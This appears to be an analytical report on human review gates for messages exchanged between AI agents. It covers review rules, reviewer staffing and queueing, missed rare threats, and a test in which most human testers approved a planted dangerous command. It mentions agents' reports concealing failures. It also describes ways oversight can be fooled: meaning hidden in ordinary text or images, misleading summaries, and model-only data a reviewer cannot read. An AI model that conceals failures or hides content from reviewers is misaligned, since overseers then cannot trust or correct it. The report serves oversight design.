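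For transfers from a higher to a lower classification, DCSA requires "two person integrity". Two authorised people must be physically present for the whole process, and the log must name both the person who made the transfer and the person who verified it. This makes it much harder for one person to smuggle something out or skip a step. But DCSA doesn't tell each person to read the file separately and decide alone, so this isn't the same as two independent reviews. Two people who each caught 80% of bad files independently would together catch 96%, but only 80% if one simply went along with the other.

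For transfers in the other direction, DCSA asks for only a log entry, two malware scans and a test that the disc is write-protected. No expert has to read the file. As with guards, these checks address malicious code, not instructions written for an agent.

DCSA also expanded the log, which now includes who asked for the transfer, the file's name, format and classification, where it came from and went, and how many copies exist. A transfer to a lower classification also needs a documented reason. Because the log covers transfers, it need not include refused files or the time the reviewer spent. An auditor could use it to find out who released a leaked file, but not to calculate a detection rate or a false block rate.

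According to DCSA's web page *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*, contractors now follow a newer guide, which is not public but is available through a government portal or on request. The current rules may therefore differ from the 2020 wording. The guide matters because DCSA is responsible for about 6,000 classified systems.

### How the rules give way to volume

DSS tells the reviewer to go through all of an electronic file, "not just random samples", but requires a check of only at least 20% of a large printed product. A contractor could therefore print a 500-page report and release it after someone had read 100 pages, although someone would have to read all 500 if the same report were released as a text file.

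Being more lenient with paper makes some sense. DSS describes printing, followed by a comprehensive human review, as the only "SAFE" way to get unclassified information off a classified system. A printed page has no layers or tracked changes, and someone can scan it into the other system afterwards. But a classified paragraph on page 312 is just as readable on paper as on a screen, and a reviewer who picked 100 pages at random would have a one in five chance of seeing it. DSS gives no reason for the 20% figure, which seems meant to save the reviewer time.

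The national rules that DSS was applying also allow contractors to use approved random or representative samples to verify the markings on large volumes of output. Sampling works better for checking markings than for finding a single stray paragraph, because marking errors tend to repeat. If a program stamps the wrong classification on every page, almost any sample will reveal it.

DCSA's 2020 transfer procedures contain no 20% figure, and the reviewer must still look at all the files. DCSA calls manual transfers time-consuming and labour-intensive, and recommends replacing the manual checklist with an automated review tool as a "community best practice". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the US military, has also turned to software. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*,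 describes burning CDs by hand as cumbersome and presents a newly approved cross-domain system as the faster process.

The written rules still require a reviewer to read every file in full, but DCSA would rather have a tool do this, and managers promise to keep transfers rare. Full reading may be feasible only because of that promise. The hospital can't make the same promise, because it bought its agents to write to suppliers all day.

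### What the screen can't show

A reviewer who follows all of these steps has looked at everything in a file that ordinary software can display. *A cautionary note on image downgrading* (Kurak and McHugh, 1992) found that this isn't enough for images, because viewers could not see information concealed in them. The paper advises against releasing an image based on visual inspection if untrusted software has handled it.

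A picture with something concealed in it looks like a picture without, so a reviewer is no more likely to block one than the other. Approval of such images is therefore a rubber stamp, even if the reviewer is an expert, is fully alert, and has an hour for each picture.

DSS nevertheless allowed contractors to release images after looking at them, and so did DCSA in 2020. For Unix systems, both tell reviewers to make sure an image file contains no internal annotations, which ordinary viewers don't show. This check covers data stored alongside the picture but not anything hidden in the picture itself. The rules seem aimed at accidents, such as a classified label left under a drawing, and looking is a good way to find those. Kurak and McHugh's advice matters when the software might have hidden something on purpose.

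AI agents are hard to count as trusted software because nobody can work out from an agent's code what it will put in a message, and the hospital has no control over the supplier's agent. If the hospital followed Kurak and McHugh's advice, its reviewer wouldn't release an agent-made or agent-edited picture of a pump bracket on its appearance alone. The gate could instead have a simple, separate program fetch the original picture from the hospital's own files.

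A reviewer has a better chance of catching problems in text. McHugh's text downgrader, a tool for reviewing text before it goes to a less sensitive system, first reduces the text to a plain form. The reviewer must then approve it in small segments, and so can't pass forty pages with one keystroke. Plain text can't contain comments, layers or white letters on a white background, so the reviewer sees much the same thing as the recipient.

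Reviewing a message in segments can require many decisions. If each segment held 50 words, a 2,000-word message would take 40. A reviewer could start pressing the key each time without reading, much as SIGMA's users confirmed everything they were asked to confirm. Short segments also make it easier to miss a secret that is spread over several paragraphs. A reviewer would probably do better to read the whole message first and then go through the segments.

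Converting a message to a plain form removes only what is hidden in its formatting. Language models can also hide meaning in text that looks ordinary, so a reviewer may read every word and find nothing wrong.

### Messages that agents write for each other

The contractor's reviewer has one large advantage because the engineer made the slides for people to look at. A message from one agent to another may not be designed for a human reader.

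*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists what a person would have to follow to supervise an agent properly: its written reasoning, its tool choices and inputs, its plans, its exchanges with other components and its outputs. This material is dense, long, quickly generated and spread across components that can change or disappear. The paper argues that users often can't keep track of it. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

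This is a position paper, so its evidence comes from other people's studies, the closest of which concern coding agents. In one, experienced developers who were free to read the code still treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could degrade as AI becomes more capable. The interviews record informed opinion, which is weaker evidence than a test of what people can follow.

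A release reviewer's task is narrower than a supervisor's. The hospital's reviewer has to check only what is about to cross the boundary, not everything the purchasing agent did. The reviewer therefore has less to read, but also lacks much of the context that would help in understanding the message.

To get a quotation, the hospital's agent might send a record of 300 named fields copied from the purchasing system. Most hold part numbers and delivery codes, but one, "appr_lim_2", holds 96000, the board's spending limit. The record is plain text with every character visible, and it would meet DSS's format rules. A reviewer could read all of it and still release the limit, because the number looks like all the others. More time would help only if the reviewer used it to find out what each field meant, and repeating that work for each message would be a poor use of the reviewer's time. Someone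 could instead do it once for the whole form and list the fields, and the gate could then refuse any record with a field not on the list.

Some short messages can't be understood on their own. "Agreed, on the terms in your Tuesday message, with the changes in the linked file" could commit the hospital to almost anything, so the reviewer needs to see the Tuesday message and the linked file. The file must also stay unchanged after the reviewer reads it, or the supplier could alter the terms after approval. DSS's treatment of embedded objects would work here too. The gate could attach a fixed copy of whatever the message refers to for the reviewer to read, or remove the reference.

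Software can shorten this reading by summarizing each message for the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer's screen shows "Supplier confirms delivery date and updates billing details", while the full message contains a request for the hospital to send all future payments to a new account. The summary is accurate but omits the payment request, which should have made the reviewer stop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and other work in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. It also cites evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

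A reviewer who approves a message based only on its summary releases the message unread. The software could still help by highlighting a key sentence in the original text, such as one about a new account, for the reviewer to read. It should withhold any recommendation until the reviewer has decided.

Finally, some content isn't in any human language. Agents can exchange compiled programs and compressed archives, and models can pass each other lists of numbers that represent meaning in a form only a model can use. DSS requires the reviewer to assume that any unintelligible data in a text file is classified at the level of the whole system. The same applies to binary databases, compressed archives and executable programs, because people generally can't judge their sensitivity without intensive technical analysis.

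The reviewer can often get around this by finding a readable version with the same content. They can unpack the archive, export the database as text, or read a program's source code and have the recipient compile it. A model's list of numbers usually has no such version. The hospital could ask another model to translate the numbers into English, but the reviewer would have no way to check the translation, which is the same problem as with the summary.

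### What a person can judge with unlimited time

If the hospital's reviewer had a whole day to check each message, length and most of the hiding places in a file would no longer be problems, but the other difficulties would remain.

| Message | Could a person judge it, given enough time? |
|---|---|
| A request or reply in plain language | Yes, if the reviewer knows what is confidential and who may ask for what |
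| A long report in plain text | Yes, by reading all of it |
| Slides or a formatted document | Yes, after opening every layer and hidden field |
| A structured record | Only with a reliable description of every field |
| A message that refers to other messages or files | Only with fixed copies of them |
| One of a series of messages | Only together with the rest of the series |
| Source code | In part, if the reviewer is a programmer who knows what the code is for |
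| A summary in place of the message | No, because the reviewer hasn't seen the message |
| An image that untrusted software has handled | Only what is visible in it |
| Compiled programs, or numbers passed between models | No, unless a readable version with the same content exists |

Even the rows marked "yes" cover only the meaning a human reader would take from the text, and they assume the reviewer knows enough about the subject. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that experts rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. A purchasing officer can judge a message about price and delivery, but if the two agents start discussing the pumps' network settings, the officer can read every word and still not know whether the hospital is revealing a password policy.

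The series of messages is the hardest of the "only" rows to satisfy. The hospital can show its reviewer everything it has sent to this supplier, but not what the supplier has learned from other hospitals, public tenders or a former employee. Nobody can rule out every way the supplier could combine this information, so the reviewer can only check the new message against what the hospital knows it has already released.

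Much depends on what happens to messages the reviewer can't judge. Under DSS's rule, data that the reviewer can't understand stays on the classified system. If the hospital adopted that rule, its agents would have to write in plain language, attach anything they refer to and leave out anything that only a model can read. Their messages would be longer, and the agents would lose some of the speed the hospital bought them for. If the hospital instead let the reviewer release any message with no obvious fault, the least readable messages would be the easiest to get through.

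## How many messages a review staff can handle

Even a message that a person can judge takes time to read. The number of reviewers a gate needs depends on how many messages reach them and how long each one takes:

$$\text{reviewers needed} = \frac{\text{messages per day} \times \text{escalation rate} \times \text{hours per item}}{\text{productive hours per reviewer per day}}$$

At the gate that handles 100,000 messages a day, the filter flags 2,009 of them. If each review takes two minutes, reviewing the flagged messages would take 67 hours a day. That would require 11.2 reviewers, if each spends six hours of an eight-hour shift reviewing and the rest on breaks, meetings and record-keeping. The hospital would need 556 reviewers without the filter, or 1.2 with a filter that raised a tenth as many false alarms.

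These are minimums because they assume that reviewers always have a message to review. If the hospital wants its reviewers to be busy 80% of the time, it has to divide by 0.8 and hire 14, who each handle 144 messages a day.

The hospital can also base the number of messages it sends for review on the staff it has. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models an automated system that passes uncertain cases to people. When there are too few people, the system allows a higher error rate so that it refers fewer cases. This limits the queue, but the size of the staff then determines how many mistakes the software makes on its own.

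### How long one message takes

The time per item is the least certain number in the formula. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged the messages that teams of AI coding agents sent each other. On one task, the direct messages in an eight-agent run totaled about 10,500 tokens (the chunks of text that language models process), or about 7,000 words at four characters per token. Such runs had roughly 70 to 90 messages, so the average message was 80 to 100 words long. At 240 words a minute, a typical adult speed for English non-fiction, reading one message takes 20 to 25 seconds and reading the whole run takes about half an hour.

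Besides reading the message, the hospital's reviewer has to open whatever it refers to, check what the supplier already knows, and decide. Two minutes leaves about a minute and a half for this, an assumed figure that may be too high or too low. Some messages are much longer. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) describes agents forwarding long records of their own reasoning, which every later agent has to process. A 3,000-word record would take over twelve minutes just to read.

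| Time per item | Messages per reviewer per day, at 80% busy | Reviewers for 2,009 flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds (reading only) | 691 | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 144 | 14 |
| 10 minutes (with a linked file to check) | 29 | 70 |

Rates from other work, such as legal document review or content moderation, would be an imperfect substitute for timing reviewers at a real gate. They show how quickly people get through items, but not whether people still catch the bad ones at that speed.

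### Why messages wait while reviewers have time to spare

In the simplest model of a queue, even if a reviewer can handle 30 messages an hour and only 28 arrive, messages take an average of half an hour to clear review.

A backlog can form even when reviewers have spare time, because messages arrive unevenly. If nothing comes for ten minutes, the reviewer can't save those minutes for later, when six messages arrive at once. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time has 12 spare minutes an hour to clear the backlog, while one who is busy 99% of the time has 36 seconds.

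Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who check AI output. The average wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2} \times t$$

Here $t$ is the average review time, $\rho$ is the utilisation, or the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews, and $c^2$ is the variance of review times divided by $t^2$. In the simplest queue $c^2$ is 1, so the wait is $\rho t/(1-\rho)$. Adding the average review time $t$ gives a total of $t/(1-\rho)$.

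The last column of the next table shows what happens if review times vary more, with 19 messages in 20 taking one minute and the other taking 21, perhaps because it has a contract attached. The average is still two minutes, but $c^2$ rises to 4.75.

| Utilisation | Messages per hour | Average time at the gate, simplest queue | With an occasional long review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
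| 80% | 24 | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 27 | 20 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 28.5 | 40 minutes | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| 99% | 29.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 9 hours 31 minutes |

Both columns assume a single reviewer who takes messages in order and works at the same pace however long the queue gets. They also assume that messages arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the queue has had time to settle. Because of the last assumption, the 99% row overstates the delays for a reviewer who starts every morning with an empty queue, since delays that long take many days of continuous work to build up.

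The other assumptions are mostly too optimistic. Agents tend to write in bursts. Destefanis and Aste found that most pairs of agents that ever talked to each other usually first did so early in a run, so a gate between them would receive many first messages at once. Agents also write at night. Suppose the filter flags eight messages an hour around the clock and the hospital has one reviewer on an eight-hour shift. That is 192 messages a day, or 6.4 hours of work, so the reviewer is busy only 80% of the shift. But 128 messages are waiting each morning, and with new ones still arriving, the queue doesn't clear until nearly six hours into the shift.

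Blocked messages add to the load too, because agents rewrite and resubmit them. If one message in ten comes back, a reviewer with 24 new messages an hour has to make almost 27 decisions. Utilisation rises from 80% to 89%, and the average time a message spends at the gate doubles from 10 minutes to 20.

At 100% utilisation or more, the backlog grows without limit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-stakes fields, uses Little's law to show that the delay does too, since the expected delay is the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. The proposal therefore caps total review time, for instance at 100 hours a week, and gives reviewers only what fits. The hospital's flagged messages would use up those hours in a day and a half, and someone would have to decide what happens to messages flagged later in the week.

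### Several approvals in a row

One task can require many approvals. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe software built around agents with human checkpoints, where work pauses until a person gives permission or supplies other input. If a task has to pass several checkpoints one after another, the average delays add up:

$$\text{total delay} = \frac{t_1}{1-\rho_1} + \frac{t_2}{1-\rho_2} + \dots$$

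A review delay that seems tolerable for one message can make a whole conversation impractical. Suppose the hospital's agent and the supplier's agent settle a price in six messages, and each message needs approval at both the sender's gate and the recipient's, for twelve approvals in total. If each review takes two minutes, the approvals add two hours to the negotiation when every reviewer is busy 80% of the time, eight hours at 95% and forty hours at 99%.

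Review delays add up only across steps that depend on each other. If the hospital's agent asks ten suppliers for quotations at once, the requests all wait for review at the same time. Review slows back-and-forth negotiation the most, because neither agent can usefully continue until the other's message arrives.

### How much agents write to each other

The largest message count comes from OpenAI's agents, which in September 2026 resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow, about 88 hours after the first agent started. According to OpenAI's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, they sent 2.7 million messages in the process, which is more than eight a second. Across all the problems OpenAI tried, the agents sent 4.9 million.

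Most experiments are far smaller. The next table shows how long a person would need to review every message at two minutes each. The third row comes from *CypherMAS* (2026), which tests whether agents can pass messages through a network to the right destination. Some of its runs looped until they hit a limit of 2,048 transmissions.

| System | Messages | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Two coding agents, one run | 6.1 on average | 12 minutes |
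| Eight coding agents, one run | 71.3 on average | 2.4 hours |
| A run that loops to the *CypherMAS* limit | 2,048 | 68 hours |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | 2.7 million | 90,000 hours |

So two ordinary runs of eight coding agents would fill one reviewer's day, and one looping run would take more than two working weeks.

Traffic also depends on which agents can talk to each other. In *CypherMAS*, 25 agents running on one model wrote an average of 46,000 tokens per run when arranged in a star around a central agent, and 431,000 when arranged in a ring. With another model the difference was much smaller, 16,000 against 25,000. These totals cover everything the agents wrote, not only their messages. A gate's workload therefore can't be forecast from the number of agents alone. Even a forecast based on earlier runs of the same set-up may be unreliable. Destefanis and Aste ran one of their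 tasks in two sessions with the same model and got two incompatible growth rates.

The number of messages can rise without the amount of text rising. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gave single agents and teams the same total allowance of reasoning tokens. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while teams took between 26.1 and 44.3, depending on how they were organised. A turn isn't the same as a message to another agent, but reviewers in such a system could easily receive more items, each shorter. Shorter items would take less time to read, but reviewers would still need time to look up the background to each one.

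All of this traffic was within a single team, whereas a release gate handles only messages that cross a boundary. If one in a thousand of the Navier–Stokes messages had crossed a boundary, reviewers would have had 2,700 to read. That is 90 hours of work, which a few dozen people could manage.

Figures for "agent traffic" on the web don't measure how many messages agents send each other. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports a count by the security company HUMAN in which 85% of agents' requests in October went to product and search pages, so those agents were visiting websites, not writing to other agents. *Agentic AI traffic from financial services industry doubles in a single month* (Hale, 2026) reports rapid growth, but one month is a weak basis for a trend, and this traffic too may have little to do with messages between agents.

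There seems to be no public count of messages between different companies' agents. A vendor's forecast of how many agents companies will run wouldn't provide a reliable estimate, because the number of messages per agent varies so much.

### Why traffic can outgrow the number of agents

A group of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of messages if the average pair exchanges as many as before.

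Message counts in small teams grow roughly like this. Destefanis and Aste gave each agent part of a specification and had the team piece it together. Messages per run rose from 6.1 with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. On a second task, where agents built consecutive steps of a program, messages grew in proportion to $n^{1.92}$, where $n$ is the number of agents. At that rate, doubling the team multiplies both the messages and the reviewers needed to check them all by almost 3.8.

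The growth didn't last. Much of it came from agents contacting each other for the first time, and each pair talked less as the team grew. On a longer version of the second task, teams of eight and teams of sixteen both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams switched to broadcasting. A reviewer can approve a broadcast once if the text is suitable for every recipient. But if the reviewer misses something in a team of sixteen, all fifteen other agents receive it.

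Hierarchy also limits traffic. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. They compared how much time coordination takes under two structures, assuming that each channel between two agents takes up a fraction $c$ of each agent's time. If all $n$ agents talk to each other, coordination takes $c(n-1)$ of the organisation's time, which keeps rising as agents join. If they communicate through a reporting tree, there are only $n-1$ channels, each taking up two agents' time, so the share is $2c(n-1)/n$, which stays below $2c$.

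Going from two agents to nine should therefore multiply the share by eight in the first case and by 1.8 in the second, the tree. Zarov and colleagues measured a rise from 12% of working time to 30%, a factor of 2.5, so the tree fits much better. The number of pairs that exchanged direct messages grew only in proportion to the number of specialists, although the amount of text in public channels grew faster. Nine agents are too few to support extrapolation to thousands.

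Traffic can also rise without new agents. The organisations used more computing power per hour on communication as their training went on. This helped only up to a point, since those that coordinated very heavily scored below average, as did those that barely coordinated.

The pairs that matter to the hospital link one of its own agents to a supplier's agent. If the hospital has 50 agents and its suppliers have 200, there are 10,000 such pairs. Doubling the hospital's agents doubles that number, and if the suppliers double theirs as well, it quadruples. Most pairs would never need to communicate, but the hospital controls only the number of its own agents.

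### Oversight saturation

In their August 2026 framework for agents that work across organisations, Reid and colleagues list "oversight saturation" as a way for such systems to fail. Agents produce more activity than reviewers can attend to, so reviewers trust automated output too much or approve repeated requests by reflex. They warn that this can be under way long before any particular failure gets through.

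For this entry, Reid and colleagues cite general evidence from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley of how people use and misuse automation, and a 2022 literature review by Passi and Vorvoreanu of overreliance on AI. They cite no measurements of people reviewing messages between agents. Organisations still rarely connect agents on purpose, so there can't have been many overloaded reviewers of such messages to study.

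The framework's main remedy is to set a maximum load for each reviewer and to track measures such as the age of the queue, approvals per hour and time spent on each item. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The framework doesn't suggest what the limit should be.

By simple arithmetic, a queue grows when messages arrive faster than reviewers can check them. Whether reviewers also become less careful is a separate question that only measurements can settle. But they do have a strong reason to hurry, because slightly faster reviews can greatly reduce delays. If a reviewer gets 29.7 messages an hour and spends two minutes on each, messages take an average of 200 minutes to clear. Cutting each review by 24 seconds reduces that average to under eight minutes.

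Bartolucci and Vivo reach a similar result from theory. In their model, a longer review catches more errors, but each extra minute helps less than the one before. When the queue is long, every minute spent on one item delays all the others, so the best policy is to leave more items unchecked and spend less time on the rest. The reviewers in the model do this to minimise the total loss from delay and error, not because they are tired or lazy. A manager who judges reviewers by the length of the queue would encourage the same behaviour.

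### Hiring more reviewers

Hiring more reviewers works well for a hospital with a small review gate. One reviewer who is 95% busy holds each message for an average of 40 minutes. In the simplest model, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts this to under three minutes. Large teams are even more efficient. Ten reviewers who share one queue and are each 95% busy hold each message for an average of only about five minutes.

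A shared queue works only if any reviewer can judge any message. That is doubtful when messages range from prices to network settings, and when the reviewer needs to know what the hospital has already told this supplier. If the hospital gives each of ten specialists a separate queue, the average goes back to 40 minutes.

The cost depends heavily on which messages people review. At $50 an hour, 14 reviewers cost $5,600 a day. If they catch all nine bad messages they see, each catch costs about $620. That could be well worth paying, since a leaked price ceiling that raised the price of forty pumps by $400 each would cost the hospital $16,000. Reviewing all 100,000 messages would take about 695 people at the same utilisation and cost $278,000 a day, an extra $272,000 for a chance to catch the one bad message that the filter missed.

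For the Navier–Stokes agents, the main obstacle to human review might have been staffing rather than money. Willison estimates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on this problem would cost $6.5 million. Paying people $50 an hour to review every message for two minutes would have cost about $6 million, including the unproductive quarter of each shift. But to keep up with the agents, OpenAI would have needed around 1,360 reviewers on duty at once, or about 4,100 across three shifts, all able to follow the mathematics.

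More staff can shorten the wait for a review, but not the time the review itself takes. Even with unlimited reviewers, the twelve approvals in the hospital's price negotiation would take 24 minutes, while the agents could write all six messages in well under a minute.

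## How well reviewers catch bad items as approvals accumulate

The staffing figures don't account for any difference between a reviewer's first message of the day and the 144th. If reviewers catch a smaller share of bad messages as their approvals accumulate, a gate could have enough staff and no backlog and still release most of the bad messages it receives.

Reviewers might miss more bad messages as approvals accumulate for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy. Their attention may fade during a shift, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and a break should reverse at least part of that. Bad messages may also be so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. This can happen even when reviewers are well rested, so breaks alone wouldn't fix it. Finally, people who work with a system that is usually right may accept its output even when it is wrong. This automation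 bias can carry over from one day to the next.

A reviewer who has just released 500 harmless messages is tired, hasn't seen a bad one for hours and has good reason to trust the agents. Any of these could make the reviewer miss a bad message. Experiments can separate their effects, which is hard to do with records from real reviews because all three occur together.

### Rare items and the reviewer's threshold

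In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target and varied how often one appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later researchers found the same pattern with letters, road hazards, mammograms and images of luggage. Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

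*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that miss rates can be even higher, with untrained people missing 40% or more of targets when 10% of displays or fewer contain one. It also cites miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not be the only cause. The hospital's reviewers would face similar odds of missing a bad message, because only one flagged message in 223 (0.45%) is bad.

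Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of item apart from how suspicious they must be before they act. When targets are rare, people may still tell them apart as well as before but demand stronger evidence, which is one possible reason they miss more of them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools earlier experiments to study shifts in this threshold.

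A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a numerical score represents how suspicious each message seems to the reviewer. Scores are normally distributed around 0 for acceptable messages and around 2 for bad ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer blocks every message that scores above a threshold. The table shows the results for 1,000 messages, 10 of them bad.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False block rate | Bad messages released | Acceptable messages blocked | Total mistakes |
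|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 1.6 | 157 | 159 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 5 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is

$$x = \frac{m}{2} + \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1-b}{b}$$

where $m$ is the distance between the two averages, here 2, and $b$ is the base rate. If half the messages were bad, the best threshold would be 1. At a base rate of 1% it is 3.3, and a reviewer who uses it is right more often than anyone else with the same eye for trouble, but catches only one bad message in ten. This isn't rubber stamping, because the reviewer blocks bad messages about 200 times as often as acceptable ones. The gate is still close to useless.

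A threshold of 3.3 would make sense if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful. At the hospital, a wrongly blocked message causes some delay, while a leaked price ceiling could cost $16,000. A manager who scored reviewers on their share of correct decisions would push them towards the wrong threshold.

Rarity may also cause misses by letting attention drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and looked at how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, a break might help reviewers catch rare items after all, at least for a while.

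The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that improved detection was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also raised false alarms, as one would expect if it simply lowered people's threshold for reporting a target. Having two people search together did not improve detection, which is a bad sign for rules that put two people on every transfer.

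The hospital could copy this by planting bad messages, but doing so all day would add seven hours of review. It would have to plant about 213 to raise the share of bad messages among its 2,009 daily flags to 10%. A short burst at the start of each shift would take much less time, though it's unclear how long the benefit would last. Heavy planting would also distort the hospital's measurements, because reviewers who keep seeing planted messages may be more alert than usual, which would make their detection rate look better than it really is. To measure the detection rate accurately, the hospital should plant a few messages at a time over several weeks.

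A filter with far fewer false alarms would also help, because reviewers who often saw bad messages would have no reason to stop expecting them.

All of this assumes that reading messages resembles searching pictures, and it may not. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* studied a task closer to a reviewer's, telling phishing emails from genuine ones. Participants threw away 66% of the phishing emails and 22% of the genuine ones. Those who caught more phishing tended to do worse on genuine email. The correlation was modest (−0.29), but it suggests that people differ in how suspicious they are as well as in skill. If the hospital's reviewers wrongly held genuine messages at the same 22% rate, they would hold about 440 of them a day.

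### What overridden drug alerts show

Researchers have studied a kind of review gate in hospitals for years. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of an interaction with another drug or a dose that is too high. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. The alert corresponds to a release gate's filter flagging a message, and the override corresponds to the reviewer releasing it.

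A simple count can miss overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts an alert as overridden if the doctor leaves the order unchanged, or cancels it and reorders the same prescription within 48 hours. Many doctors cancelled and reordered, and a count that ignored the second order would have recorded them as following the advice.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug interaction alerts in primary care, suggests that most overrides are defensible, although people often cite overrides as evidence that doctors ignore alerts. Its reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate. In 44% of overrides, the doctor chose "will monitor as recommended" as the reason. These doctors may have read the alert and acted on it without changing the order, or they may have picked a reason from the menu just to dismiss the alert quickly.

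In a study included in the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Wong and colleagues counted 16.5 definite and potential harms from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This shows that the experts who judged the overrides were picking out the dangerous ones, but it doesn't prove that the overrides caused the difference.

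None of these figures is a miss rate, because a miss rate also depends on the alerts that doctors obeyed. Suppose the software raises 1,000 alerts, 32% of overrides are wrong, and doctors are right to obey every alert they obey. If they override 900 alerts, they wrongly dismiss 288 and obey 100, so they miss 74% of the alerts they should have obeyed. If they override 500, they wrongly dismiss 160 and obey 500, so they miss only 24%. Likewise, the hospital could not calculate its reviewers' miss rate by auditing only the messages they had released.

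Rarity can't explain most of these errors. If a third of overridden alerts were correct, doctors saw correct alerts all the time.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

The largest controlled test of human approval of AI agents' actions seems to be in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic was replacing those prompts with an automatic classifier and wanted to know whether the classifier was at least as safe as a typical user.

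Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment that the vendor had set up, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

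The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
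| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with about 16 if the two had made their mistakes independently. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people. A gate designer should probably expect a person and a filter together to catch fewer bad commands than multiplying their miss rates would predict.

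The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The drop is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares testers who saw it early with different testers who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was randomized. If it wasn't, people who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

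Even if fatigue during the session caused the whole drop, it would account for only about 4% of the 910 missed commands. Had the testers kept blocking at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands, 36 more than they did. Most of the other misses would have happened with fresh reviewers too.

Rarity could explain the rest, since each tester saw only one dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones. Testers may also have brought habits from their daily work or failed to understand the command. The study can't separate these explanations.

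The 13.6% figure calls for caution. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and the article announces that the classifier will become the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The prompts also kept interrupting their coding task, whereas the hospital's reviewer has no other task. Finally, noticing a price in a message to a supplier may be much easier for the purchasing officer than working out what a shell command deletes would be for a tester.

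The study also doesn't show that careful review is worse than the classifier. Anthropic's earlier report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, says the classifier is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Willison (2026), writing from outside the company in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, fully accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

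### Approvals in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, compared with 93% in the earlier report. The difference could be due to growing carelessness, better behaviour by the agent or a different mix of users, but there isn't enough information in the two reports to tell which.

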